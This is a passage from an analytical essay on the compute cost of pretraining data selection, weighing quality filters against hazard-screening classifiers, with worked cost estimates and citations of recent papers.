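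Reuse changes the result, as it does for hazard labels. On a test of general knowledge with a 7-billion-parameter model, LESS matched the best methods once its compute was spread over ten target tasks and beat them at twenty.

### Later work on the selection budget

Some later papers make the budget part of the selection method. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (Wan, Zhang and Jin, 2025) reports training small networks on two artificial datasets, one with simple patterns and one with more detail. The simple data gave better results on a small budget, and the detailed data gave better results on a large one. The paper's method learns which data suits a given budget, but it measures the budget in passes through the training data, which is narrower than the total Yin and Rush use.

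Other studies count the compute used for selection as well as training. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a selector that let a 1.1-billion-parameter model perform better with 1 billion training tokens than with 10 billion under a standard method. The tenfold reduction in tokens cut total GPU-hours, including selection, by a factor of 3.9. In a run on 4 billion tokens, selection took 76.5 GPU-hours, or 71% of the GPU-hours used for training (calculated here).

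Preparing the scorer can take longer than using it. *TRIM* (2025) reports timings for several selection methods on 270,000 examples with one H200 GPU. Preparation took 1.41 hours for most methods, but 27.96 hours for one that first had to train on the full dataset. After surveying the field, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* that the best selection methods mostly score data once, before training, because repeated scoring would take too much compute.

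Data selection can still save more pretraining compute than it uses. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that its method reached the same accuracy as other approaches with 1.27 to 2.42 times less training compute, on average over six benchmarks. That works out to a saving of 21% to 59%, before subtracting the compute used for selection.

A selector that improves efficiency may also remove data the developer wants to keep for another reason. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a 120-billion-parameter model, explains that the team accepted the overhead of a selector because earlier work had found an eightfold saving in compute. The selector would have chosen too little of the data "most in need of protection", so the team put that data in a separate pool that the selector could not reduce.

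### A hazard screen has to justify its cost differently

By Yin and Rush's standard, the best budget for a hazard screen is zero, because the screen's benefit is a lower risk of misuse, which doesn't appear in C(k).

The ratios of five and ten therefore don't limit the size of a hazard classifier. A developer could reasonably use a scorer half the size of the trained model, which would take a sixth of training FLOPs, if it prevented enough harm. A classifier that takes only 0.1% of training compute is still a waste if its errors make the filter useless.

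A developer can calculate the cost of each additional hazardous page that a more accurate classifier removes. Suppose a classifier of 4 billion parameters replaces one of 0.4 billion on the 15 trillion tokens used for Apertus, and lowers the miss rate from 6% to 4%. The larger classifier needs an extra 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 1.6% of the compute for training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. That takes about 76,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation and 303,000 at 10%, which would cost $150,000 to $610,000 at $2 an hour. If one page in 10,000 is hazardous and pages average 1,000 tokens, the larger classifier removes 30,000 more hazardous pages, at $5 to $20 each. The miss rates, prevalence and hourly price in this example are invented.

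If a blocklist first reduced the text to 8.42% of the tokens, and those tokens included nearly all the hazardous pages, the price would fall to between 43 cents and $1.70.

Whether $20 a page is expensive depends on what the page contains. One clear protocol could add much more danger than thousands of pages that repeat textbook biology, which may add none, but an F1 score weights every page equally. A developer would get more from the extra compute by measuring misses separately for the most dangerous material, then choosing the classifier that uses the least compute while keeping those misses below a limit.

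### If quality filters stop being useful

Quality filtering may become unnecessary for very large training runs. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a random Common Crawl sample of about 670 million tokens with five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens, and the full DCLM-Baseline process kept 2.1%.

The unfiltered text gave the worst models when compute was low, but the best ones when models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for enough passes over the data. Models were judged by how well they predicted educational and other general text. Repetition may be part of the reason, because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens (a calculated figure), which had to be repeated many times in training.

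Large models could also learn from seemingly useless text. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words within additional web pages and mixed those pages into the sample. Small models got worse, but sufficiently large ones eventually did better than without the shuffled pages. The researchers suggest that related words in the same document still carry information, even out of order.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's pool would produce a better model than training on a moderately filtered version only beyond about 10³⁰ FLOPs, 2,000 times their figure for current frontier pretraining. At 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio in one of their two calculations, that is a model of about 17 trillion parameters making 42 passes over the pool (our calculation). Their estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times the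 size of the largest sample. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is limited.

None of this implies that hazard screening loses value with scale. The "harmful" data that Mohri and colleagues discuss is false information that could make a model less accurate, such as a page that names the wrong capital of France. They did not test whether models learned dangerous skills. If anything, their result is a reason to screen more carefully. Unfiltered text becomes useful because large models can extract information from poor pages, and these models could presumably do the same with a badly written weapons protocol.

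If the quality filter were dropped and the model made 42 passes over the pool, the classifier would still read each token only once, which would lower the hazard screen's share of training compute. But the screen would need more compute of its own because it could no longer share an encoder with the quality filter.

False alarms would also matter more if training text became scarce. Today, a developer can set a low threshold and discard some harmless pages with little effect on training, because there is more text than the run can use. If a future run benefits from every page, losing harmless text would make the model worse. A more precise classifier would then make up for some of the compute it uses by keeping more useful text, even though the developer adopted it for safety.
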